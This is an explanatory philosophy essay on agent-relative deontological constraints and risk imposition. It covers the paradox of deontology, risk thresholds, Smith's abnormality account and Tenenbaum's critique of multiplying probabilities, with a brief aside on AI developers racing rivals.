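# Whether moral constraints against imposing risk are agent-relative, as constraints against killing are

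## What does it mean to say that a constraint is agent-relative?

In moral philosophy, a constraint is a rule against a kind of act that holds even when the act would have better results. The rule against killing innocent people is the usual example. Constraints are typical of deontology, the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The opposing family is consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best outcome. Deontologists have traditionally held that constraints are also agent-relative, which means, roughly, that each person must not break the rule herself, even to stop others from breaking it more often.

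The standard examples involve killing, and the agent knows who will die. But much of what people do to one another only makes a death more likely. May someone impose a small risk of death to stop others from imposing a larger one? Deontologists have said less about this than one might expect. Consequentialism fits easily with decision theory, the standard account of rational choice under imperfect information. But *Duty and Doubt*, a paper by a deontologist, says that deontologists have offered no systematic account of how to decide under doubt.

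### One killing against five

Suppose that five people are each about to kill a different innocent person. Ana can stop all five, but only by killing a sixth innocent person, who threatens nobody. Nothing else of moral importance depends on what she does. The case follows a schema from Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1994, first published in 1982), in which an agent A1 must either harm one person, P1, or leave five other agents, A2 to A6, to harm P2 to P6 in the same way. Many people think that Ana must not kill. Scheffler grants that this verdict has real intuitive appeal, but he suspects that it has no good rationale.

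It matters that the five others are going to be victims of killers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) discusses at length a stock example in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five patients dying of organ failure. Nearly everyone condemns the surgeon. A consequentialist might agree, on the ground that a killing is so much worse than a death from disease that five such deaths do not outweigh it. That explanation is not available in Ana's case, because the choice is between one killing and five, and whatever makes one killing bad makes five of them worse. If Ana still must not kill, the reason must be something other than how bad killings are.

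Hammerton (2017), in *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory*, compares the rule "Each agent must not kill innocent people" with the rule "Each agent must minimize the killing of innocent people." Under the first rule, Ana and the five others each have a different aim, because Ana's aim is that Ana not kill and each of the others has the aim that he himself not kill. Under the second rule, all six share the aim that as few killings as possible occur. Ana can serve that aim only by killing, so the second rule requires her to do what the first forbids.

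A rule against an act is agent-relative if it gives each agent the aim of not doing the act herself, whatever others do. It is agent-neutral if it gives everyone the same aim, such as minimizing the number of killings. Derek Parfit coined both terms in 1979 for a distinction that Thomas Nagel had drawn using different terms in 1970.

A rule to minimise killing attaches no special importance to which killings are Ana's. One might object that the rule still gives people separate aims, since Ana's aim is that Ana minimise killing and her neighbour's is that her neighbour minimise it. The survey chapter *Deontology* answers a parallel objection about consequentialism with an example, which also applies here. Suppose that if one person produces ten units of good, a second person will produce none, but if the first produces five, the second will produce six. If the first person's own contribution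 were what mattered, she should produce ten. Under consequentialism, she should produce five, because the total is then eleven rather than ten, and it doesn't matter who produces what.

David McNaughton and Piers Rawling proposed a more exact test in 1991, which Hammerton explains and then revises. One rewrites each rule so that it begins "for every x, x must ensure that", and puts the rest in brackets:

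- For every x, x must ensure that [x does not kill innocent people].
- For every x, x must ensure that [for every y, y does not kill innocent people].

A rule is agent-relative if the x at the front of the rule appears again inside the brackets and no rewording with the same meaning can remove it. The condition about rewording is needed because the neutral rule can also be written with an x inside the brackets, as "x must ensure that [x ensures that nobody kills]". The second x adds nothing to the meaning and can be removed, so the rule is still neutral.

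The test helps distinguish agent-relativity from moral relativism. The rule against killing is agent-relative, but it applies to everybody, in every culture. Whether a rule is agent-relative also doesn't depend on whether it requires people to maximise something. "Each agent must maximize her own wellbeing" is agent-relative, while a rule that everyone must ensure that children are cared for by their parents is agent-neutral, although it doesn't require anyone to maximise anything. Hammerton's list also includes an agent-relative rule that each agent must minimise her own killings, which would require Ana to kill one person today if she would otherwise kill five tomorrow. Agent-relativity by itself therefore settles whether Ana may kill to prevent killings by other people, but not whether she may kill to prevent more killings of her own.

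### The paradox of deontology

The paradox of deontology is the puzzle of why, if violations of a constraint are so bad, one may not commit one violation to prevent several. Robert Nozick, who believed in constraints, gave the best-known statement of the puzzle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he asks of any constraint C, "If nonviolation of C is so important, shouldn't that be the goal?" Scheffler quotes this passage and takes it as his starting point. In *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues* (1985), he asks more briefly, "How can the minimization of morally objectionable conduct be morally unacceptable?"

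The puzzle is forceful because it relies on what Scheffler calls maximizing rationality. If a person accepts that a goal is desirable, and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, then it is rational to take that option, other things being equal. People who have never heard of consequentialism reason this way about money and health, so a deontologist cannot dismiss the puzzle as consequentialist doctrine. Scheffler also deliberately stated it without referring to better and worse states of affairs, a notion that Philippa Foot had challenged in her defence of constraints. The puzzle requires only that fewer violations will occur if Ana acts, and that one would prefer there to be none.

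A defender of constraints can at least say what is wrong with Nozick's suggestion that nonviolation should be the goal. The instruction to minimise killings conflicts with the instruction not to kill in exactly the cases at issue. Someone who kills nobody has fully complied with the rule against killing, however many killings others commit. On the most familiar deontological view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each agent must obey moral norms, but no agent has the task of maximising how often people obey them. If Ana refuses, there will be five breaches of the rule, none of them hers. She may have failed in some duty to rescue, but that is a separate duty and usually a weaker one. It follows, as Scheffler notes, that a constraint of this kind will sometimes forbid an agent to bring about the outcome ranked highest by an agent-neutral standard, even if that standard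 ranks the outcome with the fewest violations highest.

This reply shows that constraints are coherent but not that they are justified, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly distinguishes two versions of the paradox. The "virulent" version applies to theories on which rights give everyone the same reasons. If Mary's and Susan's rights matter as much as John's, and everyone has equal reason to see rights respected, it is hard to see why an agent may not violate John's right in order to protect Mary's and Susan's. A theory with agent-relative duties avoids this problem, since each agent's duty concerns only her own treatment of John. But the moral version of the paradox remains, because such a duty can require a person to leave the world morally worse than she could have made it. Bruns (2021) divides the puzzle more finely, into readings based on an agent's concerns, goals,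 preferences, values or reasons.

Calling a constraint agent-relative describes its structure but doesn't explain it. The explanation must come from something else, either the standing of the victim or the agent's relation to her own acts. Philosophers disagree even about the structure. Frances Kamm, Tom Dougherty and John Broome have each argued that deontology can be agent-neutral. Hammerton rejects their arguments and maintains that deontology is necessarily agent-relative.

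### From killing to risk

One of Hammerton's objections to the McNaughton and Rawling test also bears on risk. Lee aims a rifle at the President's head and fires, but by luck the President turns his head in time. Lee has not killed anyone, yet it would be odd to say that he *ensured* that he did not kill. Hammerton's point is that "ensure that you do not kill" mistranslates "do not kill", because they are different rules. The example also shows how little the bare rule against killing covers, since Lee has literally kept it.

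Lee meant to kill, which complicates the case. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, begins with a simpler one. A man puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone who is asleep and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the sleeper never finds out, so he suffers neither injury nor fear. Smith still thinks the man has violated the sleeper's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify the act, a bystander could use force to prevent it, and punishment would be appropriate. Philosophers call this a pure risk imposition because it imposes a risk without causing harm.

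A risk imposition, in general, is an act that raises another person's probability of harm without that person's consent. How much an act raises that probability depends on the comparison we use. In Smith's toaster example, a person's neighbour has some chance of dying in a fire on any given day, but the risk that the person imposes on him by making toast is the chance that he will die as a result of the toast. The choice of comparison hardly matters in the revolver case, but it matters a good deal in what follows.

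An operator at an industrial plant can vent a gas that will give one bystander a 1 in 100 chance of death. Venting is the only way to stop five other operators from each giving someone else a 1 in 100 chance of death. Nobody at risk has consented. This is Ana's problem with a 1 in 100 chance of death in place of each death. Venting lowers the expected number of deaths from 0.05 to 0.01 and, assuming that the five risks are independent, lowers the chance that at least one person dies from about 4.9 in 100 to 1 in 100. But the bystander was in no danger until the operator acted, and he gains nothing from the venting. This is a different-victim case, in which an agent puts some people at risk to reduce the risk to others.

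In another version of the case, a single rival operator is about to give the bystander a 5 in 100 chance of death, and if the first operator vents, she replaces that risk with a 1 in 100 chance. This is a same-victim case, in which the act that puts people at risk also reduces a larger risk to those same people. Expected deaths fall from 0.05 to 0.01 in both versions, but the bystander's chance of death rises from zero to 1 in 100 in the different-victim version and falls from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100 in the same-victim version.

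The same-victim version has no good parallel in cases of certain killing. If Ana kills a man to stop a rival from killing him, he is dead either way. The nearest cases are ones where a whole group will die unless someone kills one of its members, as in the old example of the starving crew in a lifeboat. Even there, only the survivors benefit. Because risk comes in degrees, an agent can help the same person she endangers.

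This somewhat complicates the definition of risk imposition. The operator in the same-victim version lowers the bystander's probability of death compared with what would otherwise have happened, so one might conclude that she imposes no risk on him. But she imposes a risk of 1 in 100 if we measure it as Smith measures the risk of toast, by the chance that the bystander dies as a result of her gas. It seems better to grant that she imposes this risk and then ask whether she may do so than to settle the question by definition.

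### Three questions

People often confuse three questions about the plant: whether there is a constraint against imposing risk, whether that constraint is agent-relative, and how strong it is.

A constraint against killing does not entail a constraint against imposing risk. Someone could hold that acts certain to kill are off limits and still weigh a 1 in 100 chance of death against the benefits. Any plausible constraint must also permit some risks, since everyday acts such as making toast carry some risk and are permissible. Burri (2022), in *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, notes that many moral theories distinguish permissible from impermissible cases by the size of the risk that an individual agent imposes, and she argues for moving away from this approach.

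Someone can accept a constraint against imposing risk and still deny that it is agent-relative. Nozick described a "utilitarianism of rights", on which we should minimise violations of rights. Someone who held this view and gave rights priority over welfare would forbid the operator to vent for profit, or even to save other people from a natural gas leak. But she would tell the operator to vent whenever this reduced the total wrongful risk that people impose on each other.

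A constraint can be agent-relative without being absolute. Some deontologists are absolutists. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) give an example in *Deontological ethics*, the traditional Roman Catholic teaching that intentionally killing the innocent is always forbidden. Others allow a constraint to be violated to avoid catastrophe. Scheffler imagines a still milder deontologist, who would permit one violation to prevent twenty but not to prevent three. All of them accept agent-relative constraints, because Scheffler's definition requires only that it is *sometimes* wrong to violate the rule to prevent a larger number of violations.

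Running the questions together is risky because the same verdict about the plant can have several sources. Suppose someone judges that the operator may vent to stop the five others. She may think that no constraint covers a risk as small as 1 in 100, that the constraint is agent-neutral, or that it is agent-relative but so weak that saving five people from a risk overrides it. Changing the example helps to distinguish these views. Suppose the five people are instead in danger from a natural leak, with no other operators involved. If she still says that the operator may vent, she probably sees no constraint, or only a weak one. If she says no, she accepts a constraint, and we can then bring back the other operators but reduce their number from five to two. On an agent-neutral view, two is already enough to permit venting. Someone who says that the operator may not vent to stop two others,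 but may do so to stop five or fifty, accepts an agent-relative constraint of limited strength.

Same-victim cases are poor evidence on this point. A person may approve of venting in such a case simply because it leaves the bystander better off and nobody worse off, whether or not she would let the operator endanger one person for the sake of five others.

An AI developer can find itself in the operator's position. Suppose that its next system might cause a catastrophe that would kill a great many people, that a rival will otherwise build a system more likely to cause the same catastrophe, and that the developer can stop the rival only by building first. AI researchers disagree about whether building first diverts an existing danger or creates a new one. Either way, the catastrophe would kill much the same people whichever company caused it, so this is mostly a same-victim case, unlike the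 classic paradox, where the person the agent kills is not one of the five she saves. However, some people alive today would die of other causes before the rival finished its system, and for them the developer's system adds a risk without removing a larger one.

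## Which risks does a constraint forbid at all?

If everyone had an absolute right not to be exposed to any risk of death, however slight, then driving, making toast, and almost everything else people do near one another would be wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Anyone who believes in a constraint against imposing risk must either limit the risks it covers or explain how it could cover all of them and still permit ordinary life.

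In the chapter on risk in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick asks believers in natural rights how small a chance of a harm violates someone's rights, if the harm itself certainly would. He considers counting an act as a violation if its expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by a measure of how bad it is, reaches some fixed value. This sensibly forbids worse harms at lower probabilities. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the fixed value can be no higher than the harm of losing a penny. If a death is a billion times as bad as that, a one in a billion chance of death reaches the fixed value, and Smith thinks the risk from making toast is roughly that large. The tradition also forbids stealing a pin, which lowers the value further.

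Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way for the tradition to separate forbidden risks from permitted ones. In a footnote, he suggested that the trouble may come from looking for a special point on the scale of probability, where any point other than 0 or 1 will seem arbitrary. A theory could instead derive a cutoff probability from some other consideration. Or it could sort risky acts in a way that doesn't follow their probabilities, so that it forbids one act and permits another with a greater expected harm. He knew of no satisfactory theory of either kind.

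### Can a risk wrong someone it never harms?

One way to avoid paralysis is to deny that people have a right against risk. On this view, a driver wrongs a pedestrian only if he hits her. But then a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person wrongs nobody if the chamber is empty, which is hard to believe. Yet it is also hard to say how he wrongs the sleeper if he doesn't harm them.

Steigleder's *Risk and Rights* (2012) discusses several answers. Stephen Perry argued that a risk is not a harm. Suppose that a workplace toxin sickens a quarter of the men who breathe it. If the world is deterministic, each man either has the traits that make him susceptible or lacks them. The figure of 25 per cent describes the group and reflects our ignorance about its members, but it does not change any one man's condition. Claire Finkelstein argued that risks are themselves harms. In a case like hers,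 an airline lets a full plane take off with defects that could make an engine fail. Each passenger is then more likely to die, and Finkelstein would count that as a harm even if the plane lands safely.

John Oberdiek agrees with Perry that a risk is not a harm, but he thinks it takes away some of a person's acceptable options. He compares risks to traps, which leave a walker fewer safe ways to go whether or not he knows about them or steps in one. Steigleder objects that the toxin closes off no safe option for a worker who is immune to it. He thinks the danger is what matters about a trap, because not every loss of options is a violation. Workmen who dig holes in a pavement and fence them off also force people to walk elsewhere, but they violate nobody's rights.

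Steigleder's own explanation relies on what people can know when they act. A man picks up a pistol without knowing whether it is loaded, points it at his companion and pulls the trigger. The magazine is empty, so there was in fact no danger. He still should not have done it, because a reasonable person in his position would have had to assume that the gun might be loaded. One might reply that what a person ought to do depends on the facts and not on his evidence. Judith Jarvis Thomson considers someone who gives another person a poison pill, believing it to be medicine. Steigleder answers that people cannot base a choice on what they learn only afterwards. His explanation seems the most promising, because it accounts for the wrong to the sleeper without claiming that he suffered a hidden loss.

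However, it does nothing by itself to prevent paralysis, since a careful driver also knows that she might kill someone. Steigleder therefore says only that people have a right not to face risks of serious harm "without sufficient reasons", and it is hard to say which reasons are sufficient.

### How small is a small risk?

The simplest limit is a risk threshold, a probability of harm below which the constraint does not apply. One reason to accept a threshold is that people disregard very small risks, and could hardly leave the house if they didn't.

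Decision analysts call a one in a million chance of death a micromort. The Open University's *Communicating risk* compares one in a million to 30 seconds in a year. It also describes the chance that a British nuclear power station releases radiation that kills 100 people as similar to the chance of dying on a ten-mile bicycle ride on British roads. Whether such a chance is small depends on how often it recurs and how many people face it. Someone who faces one micromort every day has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of dying from it within a year. If each of 70 million people faces one micromort a year, we should expect 70 deaths a year.

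Regulators have had to decide which risks to allow. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE did so, and remarked that describing industrial risk as "tolerable" was new. It extended the approach beyond the nuclear industry in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, whose criteria are based on an individual's yearly risk of death. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites where a major accident could happen, uses these criteria to sort risks into three bands. In the highest band, operators must reduce the risk almost whatever the cost. In the middle band, they must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the lowest, they may rely on established good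 practice if it is up to date and fits the operation.

Some national authorities apply a simpler rule in aviation medicine. An airline pilot is unfit to fly if his chance of medical incapacitation within the year is more than 1 per cent, which works out to a little more than one in a million per hour. The rule came out of workshops on aviation cardiology in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Some specialists have since argued that its assumptions are out of date and that 2 per cent would be a better figure.

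A regulator can revise a figure in this way because nobody supposes that passengers have a right to a pilot whose risk is 0.9 per cent and no complaint about one whose risk is 1.1 per cent. The figure is a practical cutoff, whereas a moral risk threshold is supposed to mark the point at which an act begins to wrong someone. HSE's lowest band is also less permissive than a risk threshold would be. A company whose operations fall in that band must still follow good practice, but a constraint with a risk threshold does not forbid any act below it, however frivolous or careless.

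### A right against high risks only

A defender of limits could drop the exact number and say that people have a right against high risks. Song (2019) defends an account of this kind, which she calls the Sophisticated High-risk Thesis, in *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions*. She distinguishes risk impositions that infringe rights, which include high risks of harm, from those that infringe nobody's rights. Such a view is attractive because it keeps rights weighty. If making toast infringed the neighbour's rights, a wish for toast would be enough to justify infringing them, and rights would carry very little weight. The vagueness of "high" matters little, since there is a difference between children and adults even though childhood has no exact end.

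Smith describes a case that is a problem for the view that a constraint forbids only risks above some limit, whether the limit is vague or exact. A man chooses at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which contains a bullet, then spins the cylinder, aims at someone's head and pulls the trigger. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of death is 1 in 600,000. A right against risks above 1 in 500,000 would not cover this, yet the act seems to violate the victim's rights just as ordinary Russian roulette does. Lowering the limit doesn't help, because with enough revolvers the risk becomes smaller than the risk from making toast, and a limit low enough to forbid the act would also forbid making toast.

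In the other case, from David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical and can dump it secretly in a pond or a river. If he uses the pond, the neighbour who shares it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure to a harmful amount. If he uses the river, each of a million people downstream has a one in a million chance. If the limit lies between these two figures, dumping in the pond infringes the neighbour's rights and dumping in the river infringes nobody's, so the river is the better choice, other things being equal. But the expected number of victims is one for the river, compared with one-thousandth for the pond, and if the million risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is about 63 per cent (Smith gives 64).

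Nozick considered whether the value of an activity might explain why we allow some risks and forbid others of the same size. A society might permit mining and railways, which endanger passers-by, but forbid compulsory Russian roulette with enough chambers to make the risk equal. He also thought it relevant that mining and railways are an ordinary part of life. Smith doubts this, since making toast would not become like Russian roulette if few people owned toasters, and a lethal lottery like the one in Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery* would not become acceptable just because a community cherished it. These examples count more against the appeal to custom than against the appeal to value, but the appeal to value has its own problem, since making toast is permissible even though it has little value.

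### Infringing the right and paying for it

McCarthy's solution is to accept a right against every risk but deny that infringing a right is always wrong. If someone falls suddenly ill and can survive only by taking a drug from another person's large stock, with no time to ask, he infringes the owner's property right by taking it but acts permissibly. McCarthy holds that infringing a right is permissible whenever the reasons for doing so sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right-holder. The risk from toast is so slight that even a minor reason justifies imposing it. The view also gives a better answer about the chemical, since using the river infringes a million rights and using the pond infringes one.

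This view has more difficulty with Russian roulette. It implies that making toast and playing low-risk Russian roulette on someone both infringe a right, and the roulette may carry the smaller risk. Following a suggestion of Thomson's, McCarthy says the roulette player intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast only foresees one. Smith tests this by swapping the intentions. In one version, a man with a broken toaster plays low-risk Russian roulette on his neighbour because a third person has promised him a slice of toast if he does. He has no wish to endanger anyone, but his act is hardly any better. In the other, a malicious man switches on his toaster only to expose his neighbour to the risk of fire. His attitude is ugly, but it would be excessive for the neighbour to break his fingers, or even his toaster, to stop him. Intention may make some difference to permissibility,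 but not nearly enough to explain the gap between roulette and making toast.

Views of this kind usually add that whoever infringes a right owes compensation. Nozick distinguishes paying only those who come to harm from paying everyone who bears the risk. Paying only those harmed is cheaper, but the sleeper gets nothing if the chamber is empty and cannot collect if he dies. As a partial remedy for the second problem, Nozick suggests that people could sell, while still alive, the right to any payment their estates would receive. Paying everyone at risk is fairer but far more cumbersome. Suppose that compensation for a death is £2 million and that compensation for a risk is proportional. Someone who gives a neighbour a one in a billion chance of death then owes him a fifth of a penny. She would also owe something to everyone else in range of the fire, and would need to work out who they are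 and what risk each bears.

Sune Holm argued in 2016 that McCarthy's proposal brings back the problem of paralysis. If every risk carries a duty to compensate, a person who cannot fulfil such duties has no permissible way to go about her day. Holm concluded that this problem seems to defeat a right against risk unless someone can give an adequate account of the risk threshold, which McCarthy had hoped to do without.

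People might make compensation workable by settling these debts collectively. Nozick imagines a central register with net payments every few months. Charles Fried proposed dropping the payments and letting people impose normal risks on one another in exchange for bearing them, though this appeal to reciprocity has its own difficulties. But under such arrangements, an act is permissible partly because an institution covers it, which leaves open what someone may do where no such institution exists.

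Nozick also noticed that forbidding a risky act can disadvantage a person who would never have hurt anyone. An epileptic might drive all his life without an accident. If others forbid him to drive for their own safety, Nozick thinks they may have to compensate him for what he loses, for instance the cost of taxis, but that they owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on them.

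### Harms that need no explanation

Smith's own proposal is of the second kind that Nozick had in mind, since it sorts risky acts by something other than their probabilities. Smith calls an outcome abnormal to the extent that it needs special explanation by factors beyond the act itself. The roulette victim's death needs none, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was in that one. If a neighbour dies because someone made toast, we want to know what else went wrong. Perhaps the wiring was faulty, and then something prevented anyone from putting out the fire or raising the alarm. A very improbable outcome can still be normal in this sense. Any particular set of winning lottery numbers is very improbable, but no set needs more explanation than another.

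He makes the idea more exact by ranking possible worlds, that is, complete ways things could go. The most normal worlds have rank 0, the next most normal have rank 1, and so on. The abnormality of a harm, given an act, is the difference between two ranks:

abnormality = (rank of the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm) − (rank of the most normal worlds in which the act occurs)

Suppose the most normal worlds in which someone makes toast have rank 0, and the most normal worlds in which doing so kills the neighbour have rank 7. His death then has an abnormality of 7. In Russian roulette, the victim dies in some of the most normal worlds, so his death has an abnormality of 0 however many revolvers there are. Smith holds that people have a right against acts that make harm to them less abnormal than a certain level. Low-risk Russian roulette violates this right, but making toast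 does not.

Smith tentatively suggests that this matters morally because it affects responsibility. When a harm is abnormal, other factors outside the agent's control have contributed to it, so she is not fully responsible for it. The roulette player would be fully responsible for the death, however likely or unlikely it was. Smith also keeps the ordinary notion of risk alongside the new one. Smith accepts that doubling the number of revolvers can make the act less bad, because it halves the probability of death.

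The gas from the operator's industrial plant gives a bystander a 1 in 100 chance of death. On this view, whether the constraint applies to her depends on how the gas could kill him. If the amount that reaches him varies with the wind, and the largest amounts are lethal, his death would need no special explanation and she infringes his right. If the gas could reach him only through a sealed door that had failed, she might not infringe it, because the failure would need a special explanation, even though the probability of his death is still 1 in 100.

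That result leads to the main objection. Smith imagines that a high fence and penalties for trespassing keep people away from the river, so that anyone harmed would have had to get past the fence. With a large enough population, the chance that somebody is harmed this way could still be about 63 per cent. But each person's harm would be abnormal, and if it were abnormal enough, dumping the chemical would infringe nobody's rights. Smith accepts this. He thinks that anyone who insists that the river is always worse than the pond should stop trying to derive that verdict from individual rights alone. He also mentions the option of adding a right against high probabilities of harm, which might help when a harm is both abnormal and likely. But that brings back a risk threshold, and Smith's view already needs a limit on abnormality, which he does not specify. If the limit is too demanding, more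 everyday acts infringe rights and the problem of paralysis returns.

### Control and severity

Steigleder starts from the idea that people who impose risks have rights too, and that a ban on merely possible harms can restrict their freedom too much. He holds that people may generally impose risks of moderate harm that seldom occurs, and risks of harm that they can fully make good. Someone may drink coffee over a borrowed book if she could buy another copy, but not over a signed first edition. People may also impose risks of death on individuals if they control those risks well enough. He thinks driving meets this condition because a driver who follows the rules and pays attention can be sufficiently certain that she will not hit a pedestrian who does the same.

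Other risks are forbidden by default, including uncontrolled risks of serious harm and all risks of catastrophe. Steigleder allows exceptions for consent and for social practices that protect everyone from greater risks. He also thinks it conceivable that in an emergency one may impose a small risk of severe harm on some people for a very good chance of saving others, even where one may not kill to save them. He would not extend this to a standing practice of endangering some people to help others. So he leaves open that the answer in a different-victim case might differ between imposing a risk and killing.

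This account fits ordinary judgements about driving better than a numerical threshold alone does. But "sufficiently certain" seems to set a risk threshold too. Even attentive drivers occasionally kill people, and calling their control good enough means that the remaining chance of killing someone is low enough. Control determines which precautions an agent must take, but doesn't fully explain why she may act once she has taken them.

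### A tiny risk to everyone at once

Suppose an act has a one in ten million chance of killing everybody in a city of ten million, and otherwise harms nobody. Each resident's risk is a tenth of a micromort, and the expected number of deaths is one. The expected number of victims was also one in the river case, but there somebody was likely to be harmed, whereas here it is almost certain that nobody will be.

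A risk threshold for each individual would not forbid this act unless the threshold were extremely low. Nor would a right against high risks, if "high" refers to the risk to each person. A further limit on the chance that anyone is harmed would forbid the act in the river case but not this one, because the chance that anyone in the city dies is still only one in ten million. To forbid both, the limit would have to apply to the expected number of deaths or to the size of the worst outcome. Regulators already treat the total separately to some extent, and HSE's guidance has separate diagrams for individual and societal risk.

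McCarthy's view exempts no risk, so the act infringes ten million rights, and whether it is permissible depends on how one weighs them. A modest benefit might outweigh each resident's trivial burden taken singly, so McCarthy needs a way to add the burdens together. On Smith's view, the number of people at risk doesn't affect whether the constraint applies. The act infringes every resident's right if the death of the city would be one of its normal outcomes, but it may infringe none if that would take a long series of unexpected failures. Smith's view is therefore fairly permissive about well-designed but potentially catastrophic technology. Only Steigleder forbids the act by default because of what could happen, and he adds that it may be right to err toward precautions that are too strong when the risks are catastrophic.

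### Below the limit

If a constraint covers only risks above some limit, an agent who imposes a smaller risk doesn't violate it. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 500,000 chance of death. By venting, the operator would give one bystander a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death and stop five other people from each giving someone a 1 in 100 chance. The constraint doesn't cover the risk she would impose, so it doesn't forbid her to vent, whether it is agent-relative or agent-neutral.

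Someone making toast might still have an agent-relative duty of care, which gives her more reason to avoid creating small risks than to prevent equal risks created by others, although a large enough benefit would outweigh it. She might also be permitted to keep making toast when she could reduce the total risk to her neighbours by spending the morning checking their wiring. This permission is agent-relative because it lets each person give special weight to her own life, but it does not forbid anything.

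The limit can also make an agent-neutral rule look agent-relative. Suppose that a million people are each about to give a different person a one in a million chance of death, and that the operator can stop them all only by venting, which would give one bystander a 1 in 100 chance. Venting would reduce the expected number of deaths from 1 to 0.01, so her refusal to vent may look agent-relative. But an agent-neutral rule to minimise violations would also forbid venting, because she would commit one violation and prevent none, since the million risks all fall below the limit (leaving aside whether small risks can add up to a violation). To test whether the constraint is agent-relative, we need a case in which her own risk and the risks she would prevent are all above the limit, as they are when the operator and her five colleagues each impose a risk of 1 in 100.

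## Does a chance of killing count as a fraction of a killing?

A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save them only by shooting him dead. The skier may be trying to kill the ten, or he may have no idea that they are there. The marksman believes that he ought to kill a murderer to save the murderer's victims, but that he must never kill an innocent person, even one who endangers others through no fault of his own. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, used this case to argue that absolutists cannot give acceptable advice to people who are unsure of the facts. (This is Michael Smith, not the philosopher who devised the revolver and toaster cases.)

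The marksman knows that his shot will kill but not whether his target is innocent, while the operator at the industrial plant knows that the bystander is innocent but not whether the gas will kill him. Each faces some probability, p, of doing what the constraint forbids, so a rule for one case should also help with the other.

### Three rules for the marksman

The strictest rule, which Lee-Stronach calls Positive Probability in *Morality, Uncertainty*, forbids any act that has any chance of violating a constraint. Under this rule, the marksman must let ten people die if there is one chance in a million that the skier is innocent. The rule also leads back to paralysis. The opposite rule, which forbids only acts certain to violate a constraint, would hardly ever forbid anything.

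A more moderate rule forbids an act only if p is above a risk threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 100. The marksman may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is 1 in 200, but not if it is 1 in 50. If the constraint is absolute above the threshold, he may not shoot at 1 in 50 even if the avalanche would otherwise kill ten thousand people.

The multiplicative model gives a chance p of violating a constraint p times the weight of a violation that is certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* considers a constraint that gives way only when killing one innocent person would save at least 1,000 others. It models this by making a killing 1,000 times as bad as letting someone die. A chance p of killing an innocent skier then weighs as much as letting 1,000p people die. The marksman may shoot to save ten people if p is below 1 in 100,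 and to save a hundred people if p is below 1 in 10.

In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) defines the multiplicative model more broadly, as any view on which the rightness of an act depends on probabilities multiplied by values. His definition covers some views with risk thresholds. If the threshold is lower for more serious wrongs, one can restate the view as multiplying the probability of a wrong by its seriousness and forbidding the act when the product is too high.

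Tenenbaum accepts that probabilities matter. In one of his cases, a man could save days of travel by driving his truck across farmland where children play, but he would not see them from the cab. He must not do it, and it would be absurd for him to reconsider in July because more children are about. But in September, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children away during the harvest, he should drive across if he is carrying food to a famine. These verdicts show that more risk to the children never helps to justify the trip, but they don't show that the case against driving grows in proportion to the risk, as it does on the multiplicative model.

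### Why a deontologist might refuse to multiply

Multiplying value by probability makes sense for an investor, who wants as much money as possible and can compare investments by their average return. Tenenbaum argues that a deontologist has no similar quantity to maximise. If lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect, it doesn't follow that a one in five chance of lying expresses a fifth as much disrespect. One might reply that people who multiply will violate constraints less often in the long run, but deontologists deny that the point of a constraint is to reduce violations. The reply might still persuade someone who thinks that each agent should minimise her *own* killings.

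Tenenbaum's alternative starts from the claim that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that what people can do intentionally depends on what they know. A host who ought to serve vegetarian food to her vegetarian guests must ask who they are, and can't meet that duty by reasoning that a guest from Texas probably eats meat. Sometimes there is no way to find out. If a man can't remember what he promised his wife, buying yogurt may be the most likely way to keep the promise, but it doesn't follow that he ought to buy it. He can no longer set out to do what he promised, and can only do other things, such as guess or apologise. On this view, his uncertainty changes which acts are open to him, whereas on the multiplicative model it changes only the weight of each act.

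Tenenbaum treats killing, endangering and imposing a trivial risk as different kinds of act with different rules. Under one set of rules he considers, people may not kill, may endanger someone only for a very significant good, and may impose trivial risks for small goods. An act that counts as endangering can carry a lower probability of death than one that counts as imposing a trivial risk. Tenenbaum says he is such a bad shot that someone might be more likely to die as a passenger in his car than if he fired at them a few times from ten metres away, yet only the shooting counts as endangering them. Smith's revolver cases suggest something similar.

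An obvious objection is that "endangering" is only a vague word for imposing a high enough probability of death. Tenenbaum replies that probabilities may matter only because they help to determine what kind of act someone performs, and that the boundaries between kinds are vague. Suppose a man could shoot an attacker but would very probably hit a bystander running into the line of fire. If he may not shoot, it seems that aiming one millimetre further from her can't make shooting permissible. Yet a precise multiplicative model implies that in some cases a change that small does. However, if tiny changes never matter, a long enough series of them leads from a trivial risk to near-certain death without ever reaching a forbidden act. Tenenbaum acknowledges this problem and suggests some ways to avoid it, all of which have drawbacks.

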